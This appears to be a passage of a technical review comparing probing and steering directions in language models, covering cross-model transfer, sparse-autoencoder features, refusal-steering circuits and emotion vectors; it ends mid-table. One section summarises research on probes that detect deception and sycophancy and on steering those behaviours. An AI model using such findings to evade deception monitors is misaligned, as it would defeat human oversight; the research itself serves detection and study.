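In the main experiment, the sentiment detector's input was the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. The last column of the table comes from a control in which Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for detection and steering.

Detection and steering still worked best at different ranges of λ in all six cases, but the contrast between the two concepts disappeared. At λ = τ, sentiment steering fell to 22–54% of the effect of Δμ, and in-between directions no longer outperformed Δμ in two of the three models. For truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at τ now steered better than Δμ. The matched prompt left out an instruction to answer only when certain, and without it the effect of Δμ fell from 0.56 to 0.19. The apparent ease of steering sentiment with a detector therefore seems to depend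 more on the texts than on sentiment itself. However, the matched results don't establish how well the best sentiment detector steers, because its λ in Llama also changed, from 3τ to 32τ.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model. Directions closer to Δμ worked better for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where Δμ had no useful effect. These 59 results are weaker evidence than 59 independent results would be, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and all the truthfulness results come from one dataset, TruthfulQA. Rotating activations towards a direction instead of adding it gave the same separation in the four cases where the rotation was strong enough to compare.

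A concept can also remain easy to detect in later layers where steering has almost no effect on it. In Llama, the best truthfulness detector had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. The steering effect of Δμ fell from 0.455 to 0.011 between the same layers, although the permitted side effect was larger at layer 28. Sentiment steering stayed strong in the late layers, probably because the test measured the next word and steering in a late layer can directly raise the logits of words like "great".

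### Moving directions between models

A direction from one model has no meaning in another without a map from the first model's activations to the second's. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps from each model to the other on neutral text, then used them to transfer detectors and steering vectors. Detectors and steering vectors have to be converted differently. Suppose model B's activations are the same as model A's, except that the first coordinate is twice as large and the second half as large. The steering vector (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 0.5) in B. A detector that adds A's two coordinates has to halve B's first coordinate and double its second before adding them, so its direction changes from (1, 1) to (0.5, 2).

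In general, one transfers a steering vector from model A to model B by multiplying it by the map from A to B, and a detector by multiplying it by the transpose of the map from B to A. With the wrong rule, detectors transferred to Gemma kept at most 17% of their above-chance performance. With the right rule, transferred detectors kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC across six ordered pairs of models and two concepts. Transferred differences of means kept 44–93% of the steering effect. In 11 of the 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the detector kept.

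The gap is partly an artefact of AUROC, which changes little near its maximum even when the classes move noticeably closer. When Sadeghi and Becker converted AUROC into the distance between the classes in standard deviations, detectors kept 65–79% of that distance, and the count fell from 11 to 9 of 12. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may have hurt steering more than detection. Nine cases were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. Detectors probably transfer somewhat better, but three models are too few to establish this with much confidence.

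The sentiment vectors transferred from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference of means, but steered Gemma 72% and 70% as strongly as that vector did. Most of Gemma's difference of means lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so a vector can point away from it overall and still align with the part that affects sentiment. This result supports Venkatesh and Kurapath's theoretical argument that very different vectors can steer a model in the same way.

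### Why some trained detectors steer well

Other methods sometimes produce better steering vectors than the difference of means. Beaglehole and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript and had GPT-4o rate the results. Vectors from their own nonlinear predictor did best, and those from linear and logistic regression also did better than the difference of means. Of 15 programs with top marks, 14 ran and passed at least five test cases. All the methods did about equally well on translation between human languages.

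Their detectors also performed well. On one hallucination benchmark, the nonlinear method with Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.6% accuracy at the best single layer and 93.8% when it combined all layers, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o as a judge. But they mostly measured detection on hallucination, toxicity and truthfulness, and compared steering methods on translation. The results therefore show that one procedure can produce good vectors for both purposes, but not that the best detector for a given concept is also its best steering vector.

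Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that steering with a classifier's direction can make a model translate text, since telling English from Chinese is trivial and doesn't require knowing how to translate between them. The training examples may partly explain this, because they were requests to translate English into Chinese or Chinese into English, so the classifier had to distinguish two tasks as well as two kinds of text. A vector that represents a task, such as writing JavaScript, is a more plausible steering vector than one that represents a surface feature, such as curly brackets.

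The strength of regularization matters too. Regularization is a penalty on large weights, which keeps a classifier from relying on accidental patterns in its training data. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, study it in linear regression. If one describes activations by their principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which they vary, the weight on each component is

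weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose one component has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, and another has variance 0.001 and covariance 0.003. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 3, so the detector relies mostly on a component that hardly varies. With λ/n = 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.003.

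Emneby and colleagues compared such detectors for a person's year of birth in Llama-2-7B. They replaced the activation's component along each direction with its value for a person born in another decade, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. Without a penalty, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the best penalty it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction they trained on intervention outcomes. Stronger penalties made steering worse.

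Part of the failure without a penalty comes from the small size of the intervention. Swapping a component moves the activation only as far as two people's activations differ along that direction, and they hardly differ along the unpenalized detector. A larger change might have had an effect. Overfitting may also have contributed, since Emneby and colleagues fitted 4,096 weights to 8,000 examples, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they found the same pattern in a small transformer where their data covered every possible input.

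For a yes-or-no concept, this kind of regression yields the same family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker tested. The two studies use different covariance matrices, but these differ only by a multiple of ΔμΔμᵀ, which changes the length of the resulting vector and not its direction. Depending on its penalty, a trained detector can therefore be almost anywhere between a direction that barely steers and the difference of means. This is probably one of the main reasons comparisons between probes and the difference of means give different results.

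### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) studied three properties in Llama-3.1-8B: whether the assistant is being deceptive, whether a situation has high stakes, and whether a reply is sycophantic. For each, they computed directions by difference of means and by logistic regression. They also varied how the detector combined a text's tokens, using only the last token, the average over all tokens, or a weighted average with learned weights ("attention").

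Their main measure of steering came from Marks and Tegmark. The model reads a transcript without the property and answers a question such as whether the assistant in it was deceptive. If D is the probability of "yes" minus that of "no", the score is

effect = (D steered − D without the property) / (D with the property − D without the property)

A score of 1 means that steering moved the model's judgement as far as a real example of the property would.

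| Behaviour | Best detector on new data | AUROC | Best steering direction | Detection layer | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, average | 0.72 | Difference of means | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, average | 0.77 | Difference of means | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token | 0.88 | Logistic regression, attention | 19 | 6–10 |

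The usual split, in which logistic regression detects better and a difference of means steers better, holds for deception and high stakes and reverses for sycophancy. The evidence is clearest for high stakes, where at the greatest steering strength the difference of means scored 1.34, attention 0.68 and plain logistic regression 0.32. For deception, the result depends on the test. On AI Liar, which has 54 examples, a difference of means was both the best detector and the best steering direction, although its steering effect was only 0.05. Logistic regression's advantage in detection comes from Roleplaying, a larger set on which no detector scored above 0.71.

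Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the data caused the reversal for sycophancy. The replies followed a template, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in", and differed only in the last word. Averaging over the reply therefore mixes one informative token with many uninformative ones. The attention version learned to give that token most of the weight, and the last-token detector used only that token. But they never steered with the last-token difference of means, which was the best detector of sycophancy, so it might also have been the best steering vector.

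The difference of means may also have had an advantage because it pushed harder. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each vector so that one unit should move the average example without the property to the average example with it. Only the difference of means can do that, and the push along any other direction is shorter. In the two-dimensional example, it was 1.06 for the ideal detector and 1.41 for the difference of means. The coherence scores fit this explanation. On the high-stakes conversations, they fell to 3.9 out of 10 under the difference of means and stayed flat under the other directions. Sadeghi and Becker removed this advantage by fixing the side effect, so their version of the split is better evidence.

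#### Layers

For high stakes and sycophancy, the best steering layers were nine or ten layers before the best detection layer. This makes sense if the model computes a complex property gradually, because detection can use the finished result, while steering has to change the activations early enough for later layers to use the change. The single detection layer for deception is less meaningful than it looks, because detection was nearly perfect at every layer from 11 to 20. Bajwa and Poesio also chose all the layers using the difference of means, which could have put logistic regression at a slight disadvantage.

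A vector computed and added at the layer where detection works best may therefore steer badly for reasons unrelated to its direction.

#### Judging and writing

The steering scores above measure the model's judgement of a transcript. When Bajwa and Poesio had the steered model write its own replies, a language model's ratings of those replies usually changed little. On the high-stakes conversations, the difference of means shifted the model's judgement by more than a full class gap, but the rating of its replies rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 on a ten-point scale. For deception, no direction moved the rating by more than 1.4 points on either test set.

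For sycophancy, the two measures contradicted each other. At one setting, the difference of means pushed the model's judgement away from sycophancy, while the sycophancy rating of its replies rose from about 1 to 9.4. Coherence at that setting was only 4.2, so some of the replies probably didn't make sense. Each rating is a single judge's average score over 24 replies, and nobody had checked the judge against human ratings.

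Stakes are a property of a situation, which the user's message has set before the model replies. A vector that makes the model judge a harmless conversation dangerous may be working as expected, even if there is no obvious "high-stakes reply" for the model to write. This is a reason to measure steering by the outcome one cares about, since a result on the model's judgement doesn't predict a result on its behaviour, even for the same vector at the same layers.

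### Input features and output features

Sparse autoencoders allow a similar comparison for thousands of features at once. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, took 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each feature they listed the 20 tokens whose logits its decoder direction raises most. They then computed two scores:

- The **input score** is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly which are also on its list.
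- The **output score** measures how much more probable a token from the list becomes after "In my experience," when one amplifies the feature. It also takes into account how highly the token ranks.

In the first half of the layers, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they mostly had high output scores and input scores near zero. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. A feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it had no visible effect until the model began to repeat "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about a girl with messy hair.

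Output features may still be good detectors, because the input score counts only cases where a feature responds to the same words that it promotes. A feature that reliably responds just before the word "hair" would score 0, even though it detects what the model is about to write. The result shows only that a list of the words that activate a feature is a bad guide to steering, which matters because researchers often choose features that way.

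Arad and colleagues tested this on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that rates text for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. They report a two- to threefold improvement from dropping features with low output scores. That claim rests mostly on a comparison with the scores published with AxBench, 0.19 at layer 20 and 0.14 at layer 31. In their own rerun, filtering raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31, factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Filtering also appears to remove the concepts whose features score too low, which may leave an easier set than the one used to evaluate other methods.

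Even a feature that passes such a filter may need a strong push. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest push along each feature that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with crowded decoder directions, meaning directions with many close neighbours, tended to need a smaller push. In Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the push needed was −0.55 at layer 20. The correlation was weaker in Llama (at most −0.27) and disappeared at the deepest layer they tested in Gemma-2-2B. Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along a crowded direction also activates its neighbours, some of which also promote refusal. If they are right, the features that are easiest to steer may also have the most side effects, but they did not measure side effects.

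### Concepts without a coherent direction

The comparisons so far assume that a concept has at least one good steering direction. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested difference-of-means steering vectors in Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the model's behaviour and attitudes. On average, the vectors moved the answers the intended way. But for about a third of the questions, steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

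Two properties of the training examples predicted where steering would work. The first was whether the examples agreed with each other. Each question gives a difference between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two questions give (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.89 with it. If they give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, so the average describes neither question well. Datasets with this kind of disagreement had smaller steering effects and more questions where steering pushed the model the wrong way.

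The second predictor was how well the difference of means separated the two kinds of answer, which is a measure of detection. This need not contradict Sadeghi and Becker's findings, because Braun and colleagues compare different concepts, each with its own difference of means, while Sadeghi and Becker compare different directions for one concept. A concept that is easy to detect along its difference of means can be easier to steer than other concepts, even if another direction would detect it better. The relationship isn't strict, since directions that were nearly useless for detection still steered Gemma.

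Braun and colleagues also computed each vector with seven kinds of prompt. Some contained the answer, and others contained instructions or examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The resulting vectors steered about equally well, but their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain this range, because vectors computed with the same kind of prompt from different samples of a few hundred questions had cosines above 0.99. The difference of means therefore gives different directions for different kinds of prompt, so the angle between a detector and a steering vector depends on the prompts used to compute each.

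## Which circuits carry a steering vector's effect

Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from different kinds of prompt. The vectors often pointed in very different directions but steered about equally well, possibly because they act through the same components. One can test this by steering a model and then tracing which connections carry the change to the output.

Cheng and colleagues did this for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. In each model, they added a vector at every token position in one layer near the middle.

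### Tracing a steered run

Activation patching normally compares two prompts. Cheng and colleagues instead ran the same text with and without the steering vector, and adapted EAP-IG to the difference between the runs:

effect of a connection ≈ (u′ − u) · (1/10) Σₖ ∇m at the k-th strength

Here u and u′ are the earlier component's outputs without and with steering, and ∇m is the gradient of m at the later component's input. The sum runs over ten increasing steering strengths, whereas ordinary EAP-IG uses blends of two prompts. The measure m is the logit of the steered model's most likely next token minus the logit of the unsteered model's most likely next token.

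A refusal is longer than one token, so the method repeats this along the whole reply. Suppose the steered model answers a harmless question with "I cannot" and the unsteered model starts with "Sure". At the first position, the method scores how much each connection shifts the preference from "Sure" to "I". It then feeds "I" to both versions and compares their next predictions, skipping any position where they agree. In Gemma, they disagreed at about 40,000 of 154,000 positions, so the unsteered model would mostly have continued in the same way given the preceding words.

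Cheng and colleagues tested each circuit by steering the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. Recovering 85% of the steering effect required 900 of 8,790 connections in Gemma (10%), 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama (11%) and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen (8%). These totals exclude connections before the steering layer, which steering can't affect. When they instead held the circuit's connections at their unsteered values, almost none of the effect remained.

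The 85% refers to logit differences on a fixed text, so it doesn't show how often a model would refuse if only the circuit carried the steering. The prompts used to find the circuits also came from the same test sets as those used to score them, which could inflate the result. However, circuits found with only one of the four combinations of prompts and replies also mostly worked.

### Interchangeable circuits

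For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues trained two more vectors at the same layer as the difference of means. One makes replies with the desired behaviour more probable, and the other makes them more probable relative to undesired replies. The cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.10 to 0.42. Unrelated vectors in a space of this size typically have cosines of about 0.02, so these vectors are related, but even at 0.42, projecting one vector onto another preserves only 18% of its squared length.

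The circuits were much more alike. Cheng and colleagues measured overlap as the share of the smaller circuit's connections that also appear in the larger one. Overlap was about 90% or more whenever they compared circuits of different sizes. This measure is lenient because it ignores connections found only in the larger circuit. If a circuit of 300 connections shares 270 with a circuit of 1,200, the overlap is 90%, although most of the larger circuit is different. Still, chance would give about 14% in this example.

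Swapping circuits between steering vectors is a better test. Most of one vector's effect remained when only another vector's circuit could carry the change. Random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

The three vectors aren't fully independent, because some of the replies used to train the two learned vectors came from a model steered with the difference of means. A bigger problem is that random circuits are a weak baseline, since most connections probably matter little for any behaviour. A vector for an unrelated concept, such as formality, would have been a better control. If its circuit also overlapped with the refusal circuits by 90%, the shared circuit might be the main route from that layer to the output. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, so their results can't rule this out.

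### Where heads look and what they copy

At most 8% of the strongest connections in the difference-of-means circuits led into queries or keys. Between 16% and 32% led into values, and at least half led into MLPs. Weaker connections led into queries or keys more often, and 44% of all connections in the full Llama and Qwen circuits did so.

Cheng and colleagues then tested these routes by intervening on them while the model generated text. To freeze the QK circuits, they ran the model without steering at each step, saved its attention weights, and pasted them into the steered run. The heads then attended to the same positions as they would have without steering, but could still copy different content. They froze the OV circuits in the same way, using values instead of attention weights. They also removed only the steering vector's direct contribution to the values in one intervention, and to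 the MLP inputs in another.

| Intervention | Average loss (percentage points) | Range | Average share of steering effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze attention weights (QK) | 8.83 | 3–15 | 10% |
| Freeze values (OV) | 64.00 | 47–96 | 72% |
| Remove direct contribution to values | 47.00 | 17–86 | 53% |
| Remove direct contribution to MLPs | 45.17 | 23–76 | 51% |

The averages cover three models and steering both towards and away from refusal. The losses are differences in percentage points, though Cheng and colleagues write them as percentages. The last column divides each loss by the total change that steering produced. The rows don't add up to 100% because the routes overlap and interact.

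Attention patterns clearly matter less than copied content here, but this may partly be a consequence of adding the same vector at every position. Suppose steering adds a to a head's query q and b to every key kⱼ. The score for position j becomes

(q + a) · (kⱼ + b) = q · kⱼ + a · kⱼ + (q + a) · b

The last term is the same for every position, so it cancels when the head normalises its attention weights. Only a · kⱼ can change which positions the head attends to. This is approximate because of layer normalisation and the model's encoding of token positions. A vector added at one position would change that position's key relative to the others, so attention patterns could matter more. In the IOI circuit, for example, S-inhibition heads write at one position and change which positions the name movers attend to.

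### The direct effect through each head

The same property makes the vector's direct effect on a head's output easy to calculate. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ add up to 1, so adding s at every position gives

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V (xⱼ + s) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ + W_O W_V s

Cheng and colleagues call the last term the head's *steering value vector*. Their full version includes layer normalisation, which changes the term's size from text to text but not its direction. Removing these terms caused a 47-point drop, about three quarters of the drop from freezing the values completely. Most of the OV effect therefore comes from heads copying the steering vector itself, and less from changes that build up in earlier components.

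To interpret these terms, Cheng and colleagues took each term's dot product with the unembedding vectors and listed the highest-scoring tokens. One head in layer 16 of Gemma produced words like "forbidden" for all three steering vectors, including one that had produced only unrelated tokens when they decoded it directly. A head in layer 25 produced words related to harm for two of the vectors but not the third.

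These lists are suggestive, but Cheng and colleagues picked the displayed words from the top 20. The full list for one head contains "never" and "malignant" alongside "ciudad" and "jButton". The researchers also didn't pass random vectors through the same heads. If the layer 16 head produced "forbidden" for many inputs, we would learn more from the word about the head than about refusal steering.

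Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, also found that OV circuits were important for vectors that make a model perform tasks such as naming a country's capital. They passed each vector through the OV circuits of all later heads and injected the sum of the results in place of the original vector. This restored much of the gain in accuracy, while a similar reconstruction from MLPs restored much less. They added the vector only at the last token, so the cancellation in the keys doesn't apply. However, they injected the sum at the original layer, so later heads processed it again, and they didn't test frozen attention patterns.

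### Steering the meaning or the label

Even a complete circuit may not show what a vector changes. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) describes vectors trained with reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt without steering produced about 75% of the gain. The same may be true of Dutta and colleagues' correctness vectors.

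The vectors in Yang and colleagues' experiments also depended on the answer words. A vector trained on judging whether one sentence follows from another reached 46% accuracy on a different dataset with the same labels, "true" and "false", but at most 1.3% on five tasks with other labels. Since guessing between two labels gives about 50%, the vector may have transferred the labels without the ability to choose between them.

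Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this directly using descriptions of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. They computed difference-of-means vectors from multiple-choice prompts with A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected, then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters.

One example is a vector meant to move answers from "taboo" to "expected", tested on a new prompt where A = expected, B = taboo and C = normal. The vector should favour A over B if it changes the meaning, but still favour C over A if it changes the label. The table gives the change in log-odds on each measure, averaged over three pairs of labels and four models with 7–9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

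| Meanings of A / B / C | Original letters | Current meanings |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the vectors multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 100. A vector that affected only letters would have an average effect of zero on meanings across all six rows, because each meaning appears equally often with each letter. The measured averages are 3.60 for letters and 1.02 for meanings. They add up to almost exactly the 4.63 measured with the original letters, so about four fifths of the apparent success stayed with the letters.

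Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. The effect followed the original letter, or its counterpart in the new set, more than the letter's original row, though it was weaker with the new symbols. In this larger test, Qwen's answers followed an option's meaning more than its label, while the answers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma followed the label more. Inference-time intervention also shifted answers by label more than by meaning in the three models where it worked.

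#### Depth and task

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues steered about three quarters of the way through each model, which is later than usual. When they steered halfway through with vectors of the same length, the effect on meaning was about twice the effect on the letters. The effect on the letters was larger only in later layers. This makes the result less worrying for mid-layer steering, including Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors.

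Layer depth may also explain an apparent difference between tasks. Labels dominated on a test of logical relations between sentences, while meanings dominated when the models judged actions as bad, ok or good. But the test on actions used middle layers in most of the models.

Changing the prompts used to compute a vector can also reduce the preference for letters. Gao and colleagues averaged vectors from all six letter assignments, which weakened the preference in every model and reversed it in Llama and Gemma. Multiple-choice results may not carry over to free writing. With published vectors for Llama-2, refusal rose on multiple-choice questions but not in written replies, while sycophancy rose only in written replies. But the two tests used different steering strengths.

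### Changing what the model computes from

Shih and colleagues set a stricter standard for changing a model's internal state by requiring later computation to use the new value correctly. Their state-tracking model applied its next move to the edited state 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under a second. Edits in random subspaces of the same size succeeded about 2% of the time.

They also checked that the edit hadn't just inserted an answer. When they kept the edited state and changed the next move, the prediction changed to match. In another test, they pasted in an activation from a text where the same state had led to a different continuation. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases under the two sets of rules, instead of copying the other text's continuation.

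The circuits that carried these edits could be very small. Under one set of rules, blocking attention in a single layer from the edited token to the position that predicts the next state removed 94% of the effect. Under the other set, the best single link accounted for 24% of the effect and a group of four links for 69%. Refusal steering needed hundreds or thousands of connections, but it also has to change whole replies in models not trained to store refusal at a known token.

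Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors for tasks such as translation by assigning the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapping the assignment. The effect follows meaning if steering raises the right answer's label by 1 under both assignments, and follows the label if it raises the same label by 1 both times. The part that followed meaning was slightly negative, at −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama, while the part tied to a fixed label was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama. The vectors therefore don't carry a general "correct answer" signal. They could still represent the task, since there is no obvious reason why a vector that makes a model write "perro" would also favour the label assigned to that word.

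Another experiment added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving any changes the model computed in between. For all 14 vectors tested, early subtraction removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction was delayed until layers 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama. Later layers apparently keep using the vector itself, which fits the large direct contributions in the refusal experiments.

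The vector's direction mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, the translation vector recovered 82% of the reference effect, while other vectors of the same length recovered at most 9%. In Qwen, the past-tense vector recovered 54%, but a vector for a different task recovered 67%. Shih and colleagues tested only one task in each model, so this may not be a general difference between the models.

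### From shared circuits to shared directions

Two steering vectors with low cosine similarity can have the same effect if they share a small part that later layers use. Gao and colleagues chose a subspace of 4–16 dimensions for its influence on the letter logits. The part of the steering vector in that subspace had only 15% of the vector's squared length but produced 96% of its effect on letters. They also built a vector from the gradients of those logits. Its cosine similarity was only 0.33 with the original vector but 0.85 with the part in the subspace, and its effect on letters was almost twice that of the original vector.

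The refusal vectors may also share the part that produces their effect. Cheng and colleagues kept only the coordinates of each vector to which the output was most sensitive, and the coordinates kept for different vectors overlapped more than expected by chance. But the sensitivities depend largely on the later layers, which are the same for all the vectors in a model, so the overlap doesn't show that the vectors have similar values in those coordinates. Comparing the refusal vectors' steering value vectors head by head, by cosine similarity instead of by lists of words, would be more informative.

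So far, the shared circuits support only the weaker claim that different vectors can act through the same components. Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about matching behaviour also applies to matching circuits, so we can't use either to identify one vector as the model's own representation of refusal.

There is even less evidence on whether detection and steering share directions. The traced circuits begin at the steering layer, so they leave out any earlier components that recognise a harmful request. Cheng and colleagues also didn't compare them with the circuits that produce refusals without steering. Saurez and colleagues find their circuits in unsteered runs, so testing their claim would require tracing circuits in both steered and unsteered runs for the same behaviour.

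## Emotion directions and the components that produce them

Research on emotion comes closer than the refusal experiments to testing whether one direction can be used for both circuit discovery and steering. In several studies, researchers use a direction for an emotion such as anger first to find the components that write along it, and then to change the tone of the model's replies. What we can conclude from this depends on what the direction represents, because a vector labelled "anger" may also encode the topic of the angry texts, the word "anger" itself, or emotional writing in general.

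### From style vectors to emotion vectors

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, adapted the difference of means to categories that have no natural opposite. For each of six emotions, they averaged a model's activations over Reddit comments labelled with that emotion and subtracted the average over comments with the other labels:

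v(joy) = mean of h over joyful comments − mean of h over all other comments

They computed similar vectors for positive and negative restaurant reviews and for Shakespearean and modern English. The model was Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot based on LLaMA-7B. They steered it at layers 18–20, partly because classifiers could detect the style almost perfectly at those layers.

The vectors also picked up other differences between the texts. When Konen and colleagues asked the model to describe a typical family's day in 1980 and steered it with the positive-review vector, it wrote mostly about delicious meals. Both kinds of review are about restaurants, so the subtraction should have cancelled most of the topic. Perhaps satisfied customers write more about the food and dissatisfied ones more about the service. Gerlach (2026), in *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*,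 builds emotion directions from a few sparse autoencoder features that a person can inspect. A qualitative case study in the paper suggests that these directions carry over less of the topic.

Konen and colleagues treat emotion as one kind of style. Their group's follow-up, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), defines style as "how something is said rather than what is said". In that study, 190 people rated texts from a steered Llama 3 model. Steering had large effects on perceived disgust and fear but hardly any on surprise.

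Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for the concept of an emotion rather than a tone. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, using the same 100 topics for each emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the mean across all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral texts vary most. The effects of the shared topics should largely cancel, though Sofroniew and colleagues expect some confounds to remain. They also note that the same method would work for concepts other than emotions.

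Vocabulary is a possible confound. Claude was not allowed to name the emotion in a story, but a story about a desperate man may still mention an arrest and a lost job. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this with static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context. The average of a story's word vectors was enough to decode its emotion, even on new topics. Decoding emotions from stories is therefore weak evidence that a model represents more than which words tend to occur together.

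Other tests are harder to explain as an average of word vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude two versions of a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and felt great, one with a dose of 1,000 mg and the other with 8,000 mg. In the later layers, activity along the "terrified" vector was higher for the dangerous dose. The two messages differ by one digit, which would barely change the average.

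### What the subtraction removes

Subtracting the mean across emotions removes what the emotions share, unlike subtracting the activation for neutral text. Suppose joy has the activation (1, 3), sadness (−1, 3) and neutral text (0, 0), where the second coordinate represents emotional writing in general. If we subtract the neutral activation, the joy and sadness vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If we subtract the mean of joy and sadness, (0, 3), we get (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which point in opposite directions.

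*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) computes vectors for 20 emotions in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Even opposites such as "happy" and "sad" had positive cosines, and Jeong concludes that Anthropic's method doesn't transfer directly to small models. But Jeong's formula subtracts neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the mean across emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues' vectors therefore add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative cosines. This difference in subtraction might explain the positive cosines even if large and small models don't differ.

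Jeong also found that emotion vectors were less similar to each other when they came from stories the model was writing than from passages it was reading, in all seven comparisons. But the writing method also averaged ten stories per emotion and used the middle of each, while the reading method averaged three passages and used the last token. Lower similarity doesn't guarantee better steering.

### From an emotion direction to a circuit

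*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of using one direction first to find components and then to steer. The team had GPT-4o-mini write 160 everyday scenarios, each with a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome, for a total of 480 event descriptions. The descriptions were not allowed to contain emotion words. The team made a second set of 480 the same way for testing.

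Wang and colleagues gave the main model, Llama-3.2-3B, each event six times, with system prompts such as "Always reply in anger" that named anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. They recorded the activations at the last input token and kept the cases in which the reply expressed the requested emotion. For each event, they subtracted the mean of the six activations, which removes what the event contributes regardless of the instruction. They then averaged the results for each emotion, subtracted the overall mean and scaled each vector to length 1. They did this after every attention layer and every MLP.

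The subtraction also cancels the effect of the wording that all six prompts share. But the word "anger" appears only in the anger prompts, so its effect remains. A linear probe could tell the six emotions apart perfectly after the first layer, where attention heads can already copy information about the emotion word to the last token. At that depth, the vectors may represent little more than which emotion word the instruction contained.

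#### Ranking neurons and heads

To rank the neurons in an MLP, Wang and colleagues multiply each neuron's activation by the dot product of the vector it writes and the emotion direction:

contribution of neuron j = gⱼ (wⱼ · v)

Here gⱼ is the neuron's activation, wⱼ the vector it adds to the stream when gⱼ is 1, and v the emotion direction. The calculation is nearly the same as for the fingerprint score, but it uses the activation itself instead of the change in activation between two prompts. A neuron can therefore rank high for anger even if it is equally active under all six instructions.

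For attention heads, they set one head's output to zero and measure how much the residual stream's projection onto v drops. They call this a causal analysis and contrast it with the calculation for neurons. But if they measure right after the same attention layer, as their description implies, the drop is exactly the dot product of v with what the head wrote. Both rankings measure how much a component writes directly along the emotion direction and leave out its effects on later components.

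#### Ablation and enhancement

Wang and colleagues then tested the highest-ranked components on the second set of events. They removed the top neurons or heads in every layer and measured the change in an emotion score, the sum of the stream's projections onto the emotion directions of all layers. In the opposite experiment, they left out the emotion instruction and added each selected component's average activation difference for the emotion.

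In Llama, most of the change in the score came from the first few components in each layer, and random components had little effect. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the six emotions. The scores have no natural unit, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

| Intervention | Number per layer | Selected components | Random components |
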